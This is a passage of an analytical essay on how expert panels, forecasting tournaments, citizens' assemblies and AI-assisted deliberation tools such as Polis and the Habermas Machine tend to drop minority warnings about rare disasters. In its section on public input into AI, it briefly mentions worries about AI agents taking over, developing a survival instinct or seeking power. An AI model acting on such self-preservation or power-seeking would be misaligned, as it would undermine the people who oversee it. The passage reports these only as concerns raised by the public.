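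This treatment keeps a minority warning in the text, whereas the 2007 sea-level range included no figure for one. But a minister could not tell from "some" whether the worried experts were a fringe or half the field, and "modest likelihood" may mean 15 per cent to one reader and something else to another.

The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) added specific scenarios and forecasts, drawing on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. Its contents page lists no section for differing views. The United States, which had a nominee on the panel in 2024, is not listed among the participating countries. It had commented on drafts but declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether it objected to the content or was simply withdrawing from international agreements, and if it did object, its withdrawal gave others no argument to answer.

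The United Nations has a separate scientific panel of 40 members, mandated to document both consensus and disagreement. Its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. At the launch in July 2026, the co-chair, journalist Maria Ressa, called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". According to the United Nations' machine-generated transcript, Ressa explained that when 40 scientists have to agree, "you build toward the center". The most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, and what remained was the minimum that everyone accepted.

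Ressa meant this as a reason to take the report seriously, and it is one. It also explains clearly, from someone who ran the process, how agreement trims the more alarming claims. In the earlier panel of twelve, eleven members estimated 0.1 per cent and one estimated 20 per cent. Everybody can sign the statement "at least 0.1 per cent", but the least worried members set that figure and the dissenter has no effect on it. Everybody can also sign "no more than 20 per cent", which the dissenter sets. A report that prints only the lower bound therefore omits the warning, and adding the upper bound would preserve it without including anything that a member rejects.

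The UN panel reported a range of forecasts for AI's effect on the economy, from a productivity gain of under 1 per cent over ten years to a tenfold rise in output. On extreme risk, however, its executive summary stated that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing them "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Members could accept the word "may" whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent or 20 per cent.

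*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), an Oxford proposal for the panel, suggested notes of dissent and different voting rules. An advisory council could have amended the draft only by a two-thirds vote on each change, and it would have approved the final report by two-thirds if it could not reach consensus. Under line-by-line consensus, a few delegates can remove a warning by refusing to accept it, whereas under the Oxford rule two-thirds of the council would have to vote to remove a warning already in the draft. A large enough minority could still bargain over the wording, because the report as a whole would need two-thirds approval.

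### A tournament in which nobody had to agree

Experts do publish numerical estimates of extreme risks when organisers ask each person separately. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and disease, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on short-run questions. They first forecast alone, then worked in teams that eventually mixed the two groups. The organisers rewarded them for forecasting well, persuading others and explaining themselves well.

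*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports "minimal convergence" among participants who exchanged millions of words. The largest disagreement was over AI. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. Karger and colleagues call it a puzzle that rational people with a reason to persuade one another did not end up closer together.

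The higher estimates persisted through months of argument with well-informed opponents. If the participants had been required to sign a single figure, at least one group would have had to endorse a number it did not believe, and readers might have thought that group had changed its mind. However, neither side was in the position of a lone dissenter, because each had dozens of allies. The participants also could not settle their disagreement with a test, as engineers can when they disagree about a valve, because no test in 2022 could have shown whether AI would end humanity by 2100.

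### Who turned out to be right

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups had expected much less progress in AI than took place.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
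| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

After the Olympiad result in July 2025, an observer who had thought the two groups equally trustworthy on AI progress should have favoured the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or about 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the corresponding ratios for all four rows gives about 65 to 1, but this badly overstates the case for the experts because all four results came from one advance in language models.

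The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts better for AI and worse for climate technology. Their success on AI therefore does not show that they were right about extinction as well. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts also forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

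The correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the long-term risks was close to zero. A panel therefore cannot settle the argument about AI by listening to whoever has forecast best so far. Thirty-eight questions may be too few to reveal a weak relationship, but more will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

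The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical participant's. This is good evidence for using medians on ordinary questions such as the price of hydrogen, but weaker evidence for using them on tail risks. Individual forecasters did not beat a formula that always predicts no change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen. The same formula would have predicted all 24 safe shuttle flights before Challenger. Averaging the Olympiad forecasts of 2.3 and 8.6 per cent also could not have corrected the error, because any average would lie between them.

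### When a report should print the spread

A single agreed figure does little harm if everyone in the dispute would make the same decision. The two estimates of extinction risk from AI can illustrate this when applied to three precautions with different costs.

| The precaution is worth taking if the risk exceeds | At 0.38% | At 3% | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Take it | Take it | One figure will do |
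| 1% | Don't | Take it | Both figures |
| 10% | Don't | Don't | One figure will do |

In the middle row, the choice of figure decides the policy. A panel that printed 0.38 per cent there, or any compromise below 1 per cent, would be making the government's decision without showing that there was one to make. A panel seldom knows what each of its report's many readers is deciding, so it should usually print the spread when estimates differ several-fold and the loss is very large. Officials who need one number can average the estimates by whichever rule suits their purpose, but they cannot work out from an agreed figure how much the estimates differed.

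The spread is worth publishing only after members have shared what they know, since doing so may remove much of the disagreement. The tournament's participants had already argued for months, so their remaining disagreement was a difference in judgement that more discussion seemed unlikely to resolve.

A useful spread also shows how many people hold each view, so that readers don't mistake one unsupported guess for a view with serious support. It includes their reasons too, so that readers can tell an engineer who has found a crack from one who is only nervous.

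Reporting a spread of estimates carries a political risk, because a government that would rather do nothing can quote the lowest one. Oppenheimer and colleagues accepted that agreement had been valuable in the IPCC's early years, when governments needed to know whether people were changing the climate at all. They thought that, once this was established, a full account of the uncertainty would be more useful than further consensus. They proposed shorter reports on single dangers such as the ice sheets, written by small groups and perhaps by competing teams of experts.

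## Citizens' assemblies and their minority reports

Members of a citizens' assembly are residents chosen by lottery. Unlike the scientists on climate and AI panels, who join because they already know the subject, most members learn about it from the witnesses they hear. A witness or a member can warn of an unlikely disaster, but the warning has to get through several rounds of summarising and voting before it reaches a government.

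### From table talk to a written report

Schmidt and Aitken's *Citizens' Assemblies*, a briefing for the Scottish Parliament, describes three phases in a typical assembly of 50 to 200 people. Members learn the basic facts and question experts, then hear campaigners from each side, and finally deliberate and make recommendations. According to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), much of the talking happens at small tables because some people are uncomfortable speaking to the whole room. Organisers also plan the seating so that each table has a mix of attitudes and backgrounds.

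Some questions are filtered out before anyone starts drafting a report. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) describes a citizens' panel whose members could question speakers in small groups, but each group had to prioritise its questions for the full meeting. If only one member wants to ask what happens when a dam fails, the group may rank that question last.

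*Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury* (Carson, 2017) describes the drafting in unusual detail. Carson was research director of newDemocracy, the Australian foundation that oversaw the jury. The 328 jurors wrote most of their draft on the fourth of six days.

1. In groups of seven, they spent an hour sharing what they had learned.
2. They moved to new tables and told one another what had influenced their previous group.
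3. Small groups spent 90 minutes writing down the best arguments for and against, along with other statements.
4. Jurors sorted these into themes.
5. Each small group spent another 90 minutes writing one page on a single point, which had to reflect the intent of the whole jury.

The second step helps a lone juror, who can describe a danger to a dozen people in two hours. The warning is more likely to be lost later. The juror's table has to write it down, the people sorting the arguments have to keep it, and then a group that may never have heard the juror explain it has to include it in its page. If the warning has a 70 per cent chance of getting through each of these three stages, it reaches the draft only about a third of the time, even if nobody tries to suppress it.

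### What happens below the threshold

Assemblies differ widely in how much agreement a recommendation needs. France's Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat brought together 150 residents to propose ways to cut emissions. Under its *Règlement des votes* (2020), members voted in secret and adopted a proposal if more than half of the yes and no votes favoured it. newDemocracy's *What is a Citizens’ Jury?* recommends an 80 per cent supermajority for a jury's final decision, although juries rarely need to vote and often agree unanimously. In Gdańsk, Poland, the mayor adopted the climate assembly's recommendations if at least 80 per cent of members supported them, according to FDSD, a British democracy and sustainability charity.

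*Climate Assembly adopts recommendations* reports that the French members adopted 149 recommendations. Most passed with more than 90 per cent, according to The Irish Times' *Macron to receive citizens convention members following climate report*, so the choice of threshold made no difference to them, though it would have mattered for some of the more contested proposals. The table's figures come from these two reports, Baumann's (2020) *Recommendations of the French Climate Assembly*, and The Connexion's *French climate convention voters reject 28 hour work week*.

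| French proposal | In favour | Over 50% needed | 75% needed | 80% needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum on a crime of "ecocide" | 99.3% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Climate duty in Article 1 of the constitution | 85% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Environmental clause in the constitution's preamble | 76% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Motorway speed limit of 110 km/h | 60% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
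| Working week of 28 hours | 35% | Fails | Fails | Fails |

None of these proposals was a warning about a rare disaster, but a proposed safeguard would need the same supermajority. In an assembly of 100 with an 80 per cent rule, 21 members can block a project they think dangerous or a precaution they think unnecessary. One worried member acting alone can't block either.

The French rules let small minorities publish their objections instead of giving them a veto. Three members could have a minority opinion printed in the final report, next to the objective it concerned, if it drew on arguments the minority had made during the deliberation. Staff could help them write it. The report also had to give the number of yes, no and blank votes on every objective.

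Changing the text was much harder. Members voted on each objective together with all its measures, so someone who feared one measure had to accept or reject them all unless an amendment removed it. An amendment needed 20 named supporters out of 150, and its advocate and opponents had a minute and a half each to argue. Amendments could delete or alter a measure but not add one, so a member who noticed a danger late could try to get the risky measure removed but could not use an amendment to propose a separate safeguard.

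Organisers who recommend an 80 per cent threshold seldom claim that it makes recommendations more accurate. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) quotes the reasons given in two handbooks. The OECD wants a collective view rather than a list of individual ones, and its rule of thumb is that about 80 per cent of members should be able to accept each recommendation. According to an Australian guide, the other 49 per cent are likely to protest after a 51 per cent vote.

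Spada and Peixoto object that a high threshold favours shallow agreements and the status quo, and may discourage members of minorities from taking part. They also expect it to eliminate radical proposals, though they acknowledge that no case-study evidence shows this.

A threshold outside the assembly can have the same effect. Schmidt and Aitken recount that in 2004 an assembly of 160 people in British Columbia recommended a new electoral system, which the province put to a referendum requiring 60 per cent approval. The proposal won a majority in 77 of 79 districts but only 57.7 per cent of the overall vote, so the province kept the old system.

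The threshold may also affect what policymakers see. According to *From Clicks to Consensus*, assemblies often pass on only recommendations that more than 75 per cent of members support. A minority report can convey views that fall short of that threshold. Involve's *Collective decision making*, part of a set of British standards for assemblies, calls for one "where relevant", so somebody must judge whether a particular dissent is relevant.

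### South Australia's jury on nuclear waste

In May 2016 a royal commission led by Kevin Scarce, a former governor of South Australia, recommended that the state pursue facilities to store and dispose of other countries' nuclear waste. The government then began what a speaker in the Parliament of South Australia (2016) called the biggest consultation the state had ever undertaken. A first jury of about 50 people picked out the main issues. A second, much larger jury had to say whether the state could ever take the waste, and on what conditions.

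After six days of meetings, two-thirds of the jurors said South Australian waste disposal should not go ahead "under any circumstances", and one-third supported it under conditions set out in the report. World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal* gives the jury's size as 350, while Carson gives 328. It attributes the rejection to too little information, a lack of Aboriginal consent, and no confidence in the economic case. The jury's report also cited accidents and irreversible consequences.

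Concern about a rare disaster was therefore part of the majority's case. This shows that public deliberation doesn't always play such dangers down, but it is weak evidence about what happens when only two or three people see the danger. The jurors who feared an accident had many allies, some of whom opposed the plan for different reasons. The default also favored them, because no foreign waste would arrive unless the state decided to accept it.

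The vote would have fallen short of the 80 per cent threshold that newDemocracy itself recommends. Under that rule, the jury could have endorsed neither "no, under any circumstances" nor "yes, under these conditions", and the premier, Jay Weatherill, would have received no answer. The jury told Weatherill more by printing both positions, with the share of jurors behind each, than it could have with an agreed text.

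The report was less exact on individual points, where it graded support with words such as "some" and "many jurors". Among 328 people, "some" could mean 15 or 100, so a minister could not tell how many jurors had been moved by the risk of an accident and how many by the economics. If the jury had voted on each reason separately and printed the votes, as the French rule required for each objective, the minister would have had those numbers.

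The jury also attached three minority reports, none of which was about a neglected catastrophe. One argued that the organisers had biased the selection by announcing the question before asking for volunteers, since people with strong feelings about nuclear waste would be keener to apply. Carson replies that the organisers matched jurors to the population's demographic profile, and that about 5 per cent held strong views, roughly as expected in the wider community. But matching people by age or sex does not match them by attitude, and Carson also says that recruiting activists was perhaps inevitable on such a contentious issue.

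In the later stages, some opponents of the plan began wearing red dots on their name tags to mean "no". Carson noted about 30 comments from jurors who felt intimidated by this faction, and compared the dots to wearing a "GUILTY" pin on a criminal jury. Anyone who kept quiet as a result probably favoured the plan or was undecided. In this jury, social pressure may have exaggerated the concern about disaster.

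Nigel McBride, who ran the state's chamber of business, complained that jurors had too little time and "defaulted to fear". His organisation had an obvious interest in a large industrial project, but Carson, who had no such interest, also criticises the preparation. The opening presentations explained how the royal commission had worked, but jurors wanted to know what the state would build, which was a concrete bunker the size of a stadium, several hundred metres underground. Sessions on the fifth day ran late and cut into the time for drafting. The government's publicity looked so one-sided that jurors suspected the government had already decided in favour.

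Refusing when in doubt is reasonable if accepting would be hard to undo. South Australia could refuse the waste in 2016 and reconsider ten years later, but it could not easily send the waste back after accepting it. However, missing information is a reason to wait, and refusing "under any circumstances" also rules out accepting the waste once the information is available. Some jurors may have meant only "not on what we know now". The split doesn't show how many did, or whether the majority overestimated the danger.

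### Who is missing from the room

A warning cannot be buried if nobody present knows of the danger. The chance that a randomly chosen assembly of *n* people contains nobody who holds a view shared by 2 per cent of the public is

0.98^n.

For an assembly of 100, this is about 13 per cent. The table also gives the chance of finding at least three such people, the number the French rules required for a minority opinion.

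| Members | Chance that nobody holds the view | Chance that at least three do |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 45% | 5% |
| 100 | 13% | 32% |
| 150 | 5% | 58% |
| 328 | 0.1% | 96% |

The first row is the most typical. Spada and Peixoto report that in an OECD database of assemblies and similar bodies, the median body has 40 participants and three-quarters have fewer than 78. They calculate that if 60 per cent of the public favours a policy, the share in favour in a random sample of 40 will usually fall between 45 and 75 per cent.

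Real assemblies are also far from random samples, because most people decline the invitation. The median acceptance rate in the database is 4 per cent. If the 2 per cent who hold the view are half as likely as others to accept, the chance that an assembly of 100 contains none of them rises from 13 to 36 per cent. If they are twice as likely to accept, as anti-nuclear campaigners might be, it falls to 2 per cent.

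Organisers try to correct the balance by filling quotas for characteristics such as age and education. Spada and Peixoto show that this quickly becomes impractical. With five equal groups for each of age, income, education and region, and two for gender, an assembly needs 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 1,250 members to include one person from every combination. Even then, the quotas would not ensure a place for someone who understands corrosion in steel containers. If one resident in 10,000 has that knowledge, an assembly of 100 has about a 1 per cent chance of including such a person.

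An assembly therefore depends mainly on its witnesses for technical warnings, and whoever chooses the witnesses strongly influences which dangers members hear about. Another remedy is to have someone speak for people who are absent. *The Empty Chair* (2025) describes a trial of a language-model tool that voiced missing perspectives at a three-day assembly of 19 students. If 2 per cent of a population hold a view, a randomly selected group of 19 has a 68 per cent chance of including none of them.

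Some practitioners defend the 80 per cent rule as a way to compensate for small samples. If 80 per cent of members support a proposal, the sample could overstate public support by nearly 30 percentage points and most of the public would still agree. Spada and Peixoto answer that members change their minds in response to one another, so leaving out a person may also leave out an argument. If an assembly never hears an argument or warning that would have persuaded everyone to choose option B, it may choose option A almost unanimously and clear any threshold.

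They also point out that two equally representative assemblies can reach different decisions because of who happens to speak well or sit together. Making a single assembly larger doesn't necessarily reduce these group effects. To average them out, organisers would have to run several assemblies independently and combine the results. Carson reached a similar idea by a different route, concluding in hindsight that the nuclear jury should have started as seven local juries of 40 to 50 people, each choosing its own witnesses. About four of the seven would then have included someone who held a view shared by 2 per cent of the public.

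Averaging the seven results would be a mistake for a warning, though. If one jury finds a serious fault in the design of the containers and the other six never hear of it, the average will make the fault look unimportant. The six need to hear the evidence before anyone counts votes. Perfect representation wouldn't solve this either, because a view held by 2 per cent of the public would get only 2 per cent of the seats.

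Spada and Peixoto, who advocate citizens' assemblies, prefer to justify them as a defence against capture by organised groups. They cite an online forum where President Obama invited questions from the public. More than 92,000 people took part, and after a lobby group's campaign, seven of the ten most popular questions on the budget were about legalising marijuana. Choosing members by lottery makes such capture much harder. It also keeps out most of the people who would volunteer because they know about a particular danger, so an assembly needs some other way to hear from them.

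### Recording opinions without seeking agreement

A deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, produces no joint recommendation. Organisers survey a random sample of people, bring them together to discuss the issue and question experts, and then survey them again in private. If 2 per cent of participants still expect a disaster at the end, organisers can publish that figure without those participants having to persuade their discussion group to record their view.

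The questionnaire could even ask each person how likely an accident is. A government would then know the spread of estimates, which it cannot recover from words like "many". Spada and Peixoto add that organisers can also combine results from several polls fairly easily, because participants rank or rate options fixed in advance.

Fixed options leave out dangers the organisers have not thought of. If the questionnaire asks only about leaks and earthquakes, a participant who has worked out that a ship could sink in the harbour cannot record that danger. An assembly that writes its own report can include it. Carson also considers deliberative polls closer to surveys, without the depth of reading that a citizens' jury requires. A participant who reads less is less likely to find an error in the official case.

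Private answers also don't undo the effect of the discussion, which may have moved participants further towards the side the group already favoured. A poll can record only the doubts people still hold at the end, so it misses any that someone gave up because everyone else at the table seemed confident.

### When the agreement outlives the evidence

Even an assembly that was right to dismiss a warning may need to reconsider it years later. In what Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer call a "consensus paradox", deliberation aims at agreement, but agreement may remove the disagreement that good deliberation depends on. They quote John Stuart Mill's warning that people who never have to defend an opinion, even a true one, come to hold it "in the manner of a prejudice".

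The damage could spread to other decisions. Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer imagine a parliament that unanimously bans abortion because it considers an embryo a human being. When it later decides on embryo research, it relies on a premise nobody has challenged for years. An assembly might similarly agree that waste containers cannot leak, and officials might then plan the transport routes on that assumption without checking it again.

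One reply is that few theorists of deliberation still insist on complete consensus, and many accept a compromise or agreement on what the dispute is about. Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer answer that people who give reasons are trying to persuade everyone else, so they still aim for agreement even if they settle for less. On their account, a jury split two to one is in a better position than a unanimous one, because a third of its members can still explain what is wrong with the majority's case.

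The argument is plausible, but part of its support is indirect. Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer cite Asch's experiments, in which students faced a unanimous majority, to show that agreement leads to conformity. Those students had not previously reached an agreement with the others by exchanging reasons. A group that has done so might remember its arguments better because it worked through them.

Most assemblies also disband once they have reported, so their members seldom have to reopen the question together. The paradox matters more for permanent bodies and for officials who inherit the recommendation. East Belgium has the world's first permanent citizens' council with the power to set agendas, according to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026). Spada and Peixoto note that permanent Belgian bodies select new participants every year. New members have no earlier agreement to defend, so they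 should find it easier to disagree. But they won't know why their predecessors dismissed a danger unless somebody wrote the arguments down.

### Following a warning from the table to the report

No published study appears to have traced dissenting members' statements from an assembly's table notes to its final report, so the claim that citizens' assemblies bury minority warnings is untested. South Australia's minority reports cannot be used to test it because they omit any dissent that was dropped earlier in the process.

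Assemblies can keep the records needed to trace minority warnings. The organisers of the energy panel in *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* recorded and transcribed its group conversations under a confidentiality agreement. Researchers with access to such records could mark each statement about a possible disaster, count the members who supported it, and check whether it appeared in the table's notes, the draft and the report. They would also need to ask members privately whether they had kept any worries to themselves.

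To find out whether an assembly filters out warnings in particular, researchers would have to compare how often its report includes warnings and other statements with equally few supporters, such as complaints about cost. A count of lost warnings would not be enough, because a short report has to leave out most of what people say. If 6 of 40 warnings reached the report and 14 of 40 comparable complaints did, the assembly would be filtering out warnings in particular. Equal rates would mean it was treating warnings like any other minority view. Experts who did not know which statements had reached the report could then judge the strength of the evidence for each, to separate the warnings that members had good reason to drop from those that deserved a place.

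## Alignment assemblies and AI-written group statements

Tracing what happened to a warning in a citizens' assembly requires recordings and transcripts of the table discussions. Online public-input processes make this easier because the software stores each statement and vote. Organisers have used several of them to ask how companies should build and govern AI, a subject on which warnings of catastrophe are common. In some, participants only vote on one another's statements. In others, a language model drafts a group statement from what everyone has written, so a warning can also be lost during drafting.

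### A ranking of 136 worries

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports how 1,000 Americans ranked what they wanted from safe AI. The sample matched the US population by age, gender, income and region, and OpenAI agreed beforehand to consider the results and respond to them. Over two weeks in June 2023, participants used a website to choose between pairs of statements, and they could also add their own. The final list had 136 statements, 92 from the organisers and 44 from participants. Each received a score based on how many of its pairings it won and lost.

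| Statement | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| People should fully understand AI, because over-reliance "is a huge concern" | 67 | 1st |
| "Sufficient regulations" should make AI a positive for society | 66 | 2nd |
| "AI models are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons" | 35 | 134th |
| AI models should be "free to speak as they wish just like people are" | 33 | 135th |
| "Get rid of regulations and disclaimers" and let AI run wild | 20 | 136th |

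The category averages suggest that the public did not dismiss warnings about dangerous AI, although a quick reading of the results gives that impression. The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories. "Advanced AI", which covered dangers such as AI agents taking over or developing a survival instinct, had the sixth-highest average score. Three of the five categories above it were about how to manage risks (oversight, understanding and governance). Among the 11 categories that named a type of risk, Advanced AI came third, behind misuse and unreliable or untruthful output.

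### The risk, the remedy or the wording

The statement about nuclear weapons combines a risk with a remedy, so someone who thought AI models were dangerous could still vote against it because nuclear-style controls seemed excessive. Participants wanted some regulation, since they ranked a call for it second and a call to abolish it last. They may therefore have objected more to the comparison with nuclear weapons than to the idea that AI is dangerous.

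The wording may also have lost it votes. Every statement was supposed to complete a sentence that began "I want to make sure", so this one reads as a wish for AI models to be dangerous. A statement could still rank high despite awkward grammar, since the one in third place also fitted the sentence badly. But small differences in phrasing seem to have mattered. A statement about models being "used to spread misinformation" came 8th, while one about models being "used for disinformation" came 35th.

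A statement can also rank low even when most people share the worry it expresses. Suppose all 100 people in a group fear that AI could threaten human survival, but 70 of them are more worried about scams. The survival statement would lose to the scam statement by 70 votes to 30, but a poll that asked only about survival would find that everyone was concerned. Polls in which most people worry about extinction would therefore not contradict the 2023 ranking, because the ranking measures which worry people put first, not how many people have each worry.

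The ranking also cannot show that deliberation buried anything, because participants did not deliberate. They chose between pairs of statements without hearing anyone's reasons. The expert with the best evidence of danger had one vote per pair, like everyone else, and no chance to explain that evidence.

Before the vote, the moderators removed a participant's statement that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL", under a rule, fixed in advance, against statements they could not act on. The organisers wanted to learn which risks AI developers should test for, and a demand to stop altogether doesn't suggest a test. But someone who believes that a technology could end in catastrophe is more likely than others to want it stopped, so a rule like this tends to remove the most alarmed participants' statements first. Because the statement was removed, nobody can tell what share of the other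 participants would have preferred it to the other statements.

Six participants later joined a roundtable with OpenAI, where they could give reasons. One feared that governments and other people would come to rely on AI for every decision, making people "lose control over our life". The organisers reported this remark under over-reliance, a milder category than some people who share the worry would choose, and recommended tests for over-reliance. OpenAI agreed that over-reliance needed more thorough evaluation. An appendix included a suggestion to test AI systems for power-seeking as well, but this was not among the six recommendations.

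### How Polis finds agreement

Polis is open-source software for finding points of agreement in a large group. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, in *Polis*, describe how it works.

1. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can submit their own. They cannot reply to one another.
2. The software places each participant on a two-dimensional map, so that people who vote alike sit close together.
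3. It divides the map into between two and five opinion groups.
4. It gives each statement a group-aware consensus score.

To calculate the score, the software estimates the share of each opinion group that agrees with the statement and multiplies the shares together:

score = product over all groups of (A + 1)/(N + 2),

where A is the number of people in the group who agree and N is the number who voted. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody in the group has voted yet.

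Suppose there are two opinion groups, of 600 and 400 people, and everyone votes on everything.

| Statement | Agree in the group of 600 | Agree in the group of 400 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warning of disaster | 30 | 160 | 19% | 0.02 |
| A view popular only in the larger group | 570 | 20 | 59% | 0.05 |
| A view popular in both groups | 480 | 320 | 80% | 0.64 |

The second row shows why Small and colleagues think the score helps protect people from the tyranny of the majority. A simple vote would have adopted the statement in that row even though nearly everyone in the smaller group objected. But the multiplication that lets the smaller group keep out a statement it dislikes also keeps out the warning, which 40 per cent of that group supports. The score gives a minority something close to a veto over the consensus but doesn't help it add statements of its own.

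Polis also lists, for each group, the statements that its members are much more likely to support than outsiders are. Members of the smaller group are about eight times as likely to agree with the warning, so it could well appear on their list. Whether a government or company sees it depends on which list the organisers pass on. A lone engineer's warning is less likely to appear on either list, since one person's votes are unlikely to form a group.

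The software also affects how many people read a warning in the first place. It chooses which statement to show next at random, but with odds proportional to

[P(agree) × (1 − P(pass)) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²,

where N is the number of votes so far and E measures how strongly the statement separates people on the map. Take two statements with 40 votes each, equal passes and equal E. If 32 people agreed with one and 4 with the other, the popular one is about 44 times as likely to appear next. This saves participants' time, but it also means that a warning which fails to persuade its first readers may get few others. The last term softens the problem by giving every new statement a large boost, and a divisive warning can gain from a high E.

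A warning may win more agreement if it is framed as a proposed precaution, because people who disagree about how likely an accident is can still agree to prepare for one. In 2015, organisers in Taiwan used Polis to discuss whether the ride-hailing company Uber should operate there. Supporters and opponents disagreed about whether Uber's drivers were safer than taxi drivers, but both agreed that drivers should have liability insurance.

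### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic trained its Claude models partly with a constitution, a list of principles for choosing the better of two responses. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to write a constitution with the public. They recruited 1,002 American adults, screening out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. The participants started with 21 sample statements and cast 38,252 votes.

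Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderation. The moderators removed duplicates, which lost no ideas, but they also removed statements they thought irrelevant. One was "The AI should report illegal activity", which they removed because the model had no way of reporting anything. An AI agent with access to e-mail could report a crime, so a statement that was irrelevant to a chatbot in 2023 may matter for a later system.

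The researchers then took the statements with the highest group-aware scores until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score included was 0.723. Polis had found two opinion groups, so a statement equally popular in both needed about 85 per cent support in each. The example above, with 80 per cent in each group, would have been excluded. If Polis had found three groups, the same cut-off would have required about 90 per cent in each. The 85 per cent level followed from the length of an existing document, and nobody had decided that it was the right level of agreement. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point for the cut-off.

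An appendix gives examples of statements the constitution left out. "AI should be an ordained minister" and "AI should have emotion" had too little support overall. Two other statements split the opinion groups: that AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and that it should put personal responsibility and liberty before collective welfare. The constitution therefore omits this disagreement about values, although the appendix shows it.

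*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The criticism is right about small minorities, whose statements had almost no chance of becoming principles. But it understates how much agreement a statement needed, since a view with 59 per cent support could score 0.05.

Concern about catastrophe still made it into the final 75 principles. One favours the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans", and another the response less likely to "threaten humanity or act to eradicate humanity". This supports the view that the nuclear-weapons statement failed because of its remedy or its wording. The comparison is loose, though, because people can agree that AI should not eradicate humanity without committing to give anything up to prevent it. People with very different estimates of the danger can accept that principle, just as they can accept the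 UN panel's "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

The public constitution also gave this danger less emphasis than Anthropic's own. The researchers merged statements that repeated one another, to avoid accidentally giving any idea extra weight. At least three of Anthropic's 58 principles favoured, in different words, the response that posed less risk to humanity. Only one of the public's 75 principles did so directly. If training uses each principle equally often, that idea's share falls from about 5 per cent to just over 1 per cent, the same as the share for being "most friendly". Counting every idea once treats participants fairly, but it ignores how much is at stake in each idea.

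The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The two performed about equally on language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias. The researchers did not test for dangerous behaviour such as power-seeking, or directly measure whether the models followed their principles, so the experiment shows what happened to the statements but not whether the lighter emphasis on catastrophe changed anything in practice.

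### How the Habermas Machine writes for a group

Polis counts votes on participants' unedited statements, while the Habermas Machine, an AI system built at Google DeepMind, writes new text meant to capture what a group can agree on. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five.

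1. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings.
4. The system repeats this to produce several winners. Members rank them, and the same voting rule picks one.
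5. Each member privately writes a critique of that statement.
6. The system drafts and ranks again, using the opinions, the first statement and the critiques. Members vote on the revised statements and finally choose between the first winner and the revised one.

A full round takes about 15 minutes. The system draws 16 drafts for each simulated election and offers members four winners (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026, *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*). Most of the selection therefore happens before any human sees a draft. If the drafting model omits a warning from all 16 drafts, or the second model misjudges how much one member cares about it, members can restore it only through their critiques.

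Tessler and colleagues first compared the system with human mediators, whom they had trained and offered a bonus for popular statements. Members preferred the AI's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. Outside judges rated the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings showed no significant difference between the AI's and the mediators' statements in whether they included the minority's view.

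To measure the minority's influence, the researchers converted each text into a list of 768 numbers and placed it on a line running from "disagree" to "agree". They then calculated how much weight the minority's opinions would need in a weighted average to produce the group statement's position. On a scale where the minority's average opinion is 0 and the majority's is 100, a proportional statement would sit at 71, because the minority made up 29 per cent of the group on average. The first statements were at 71, a minority weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the statements moved to 64, a minority weight of 0.36.

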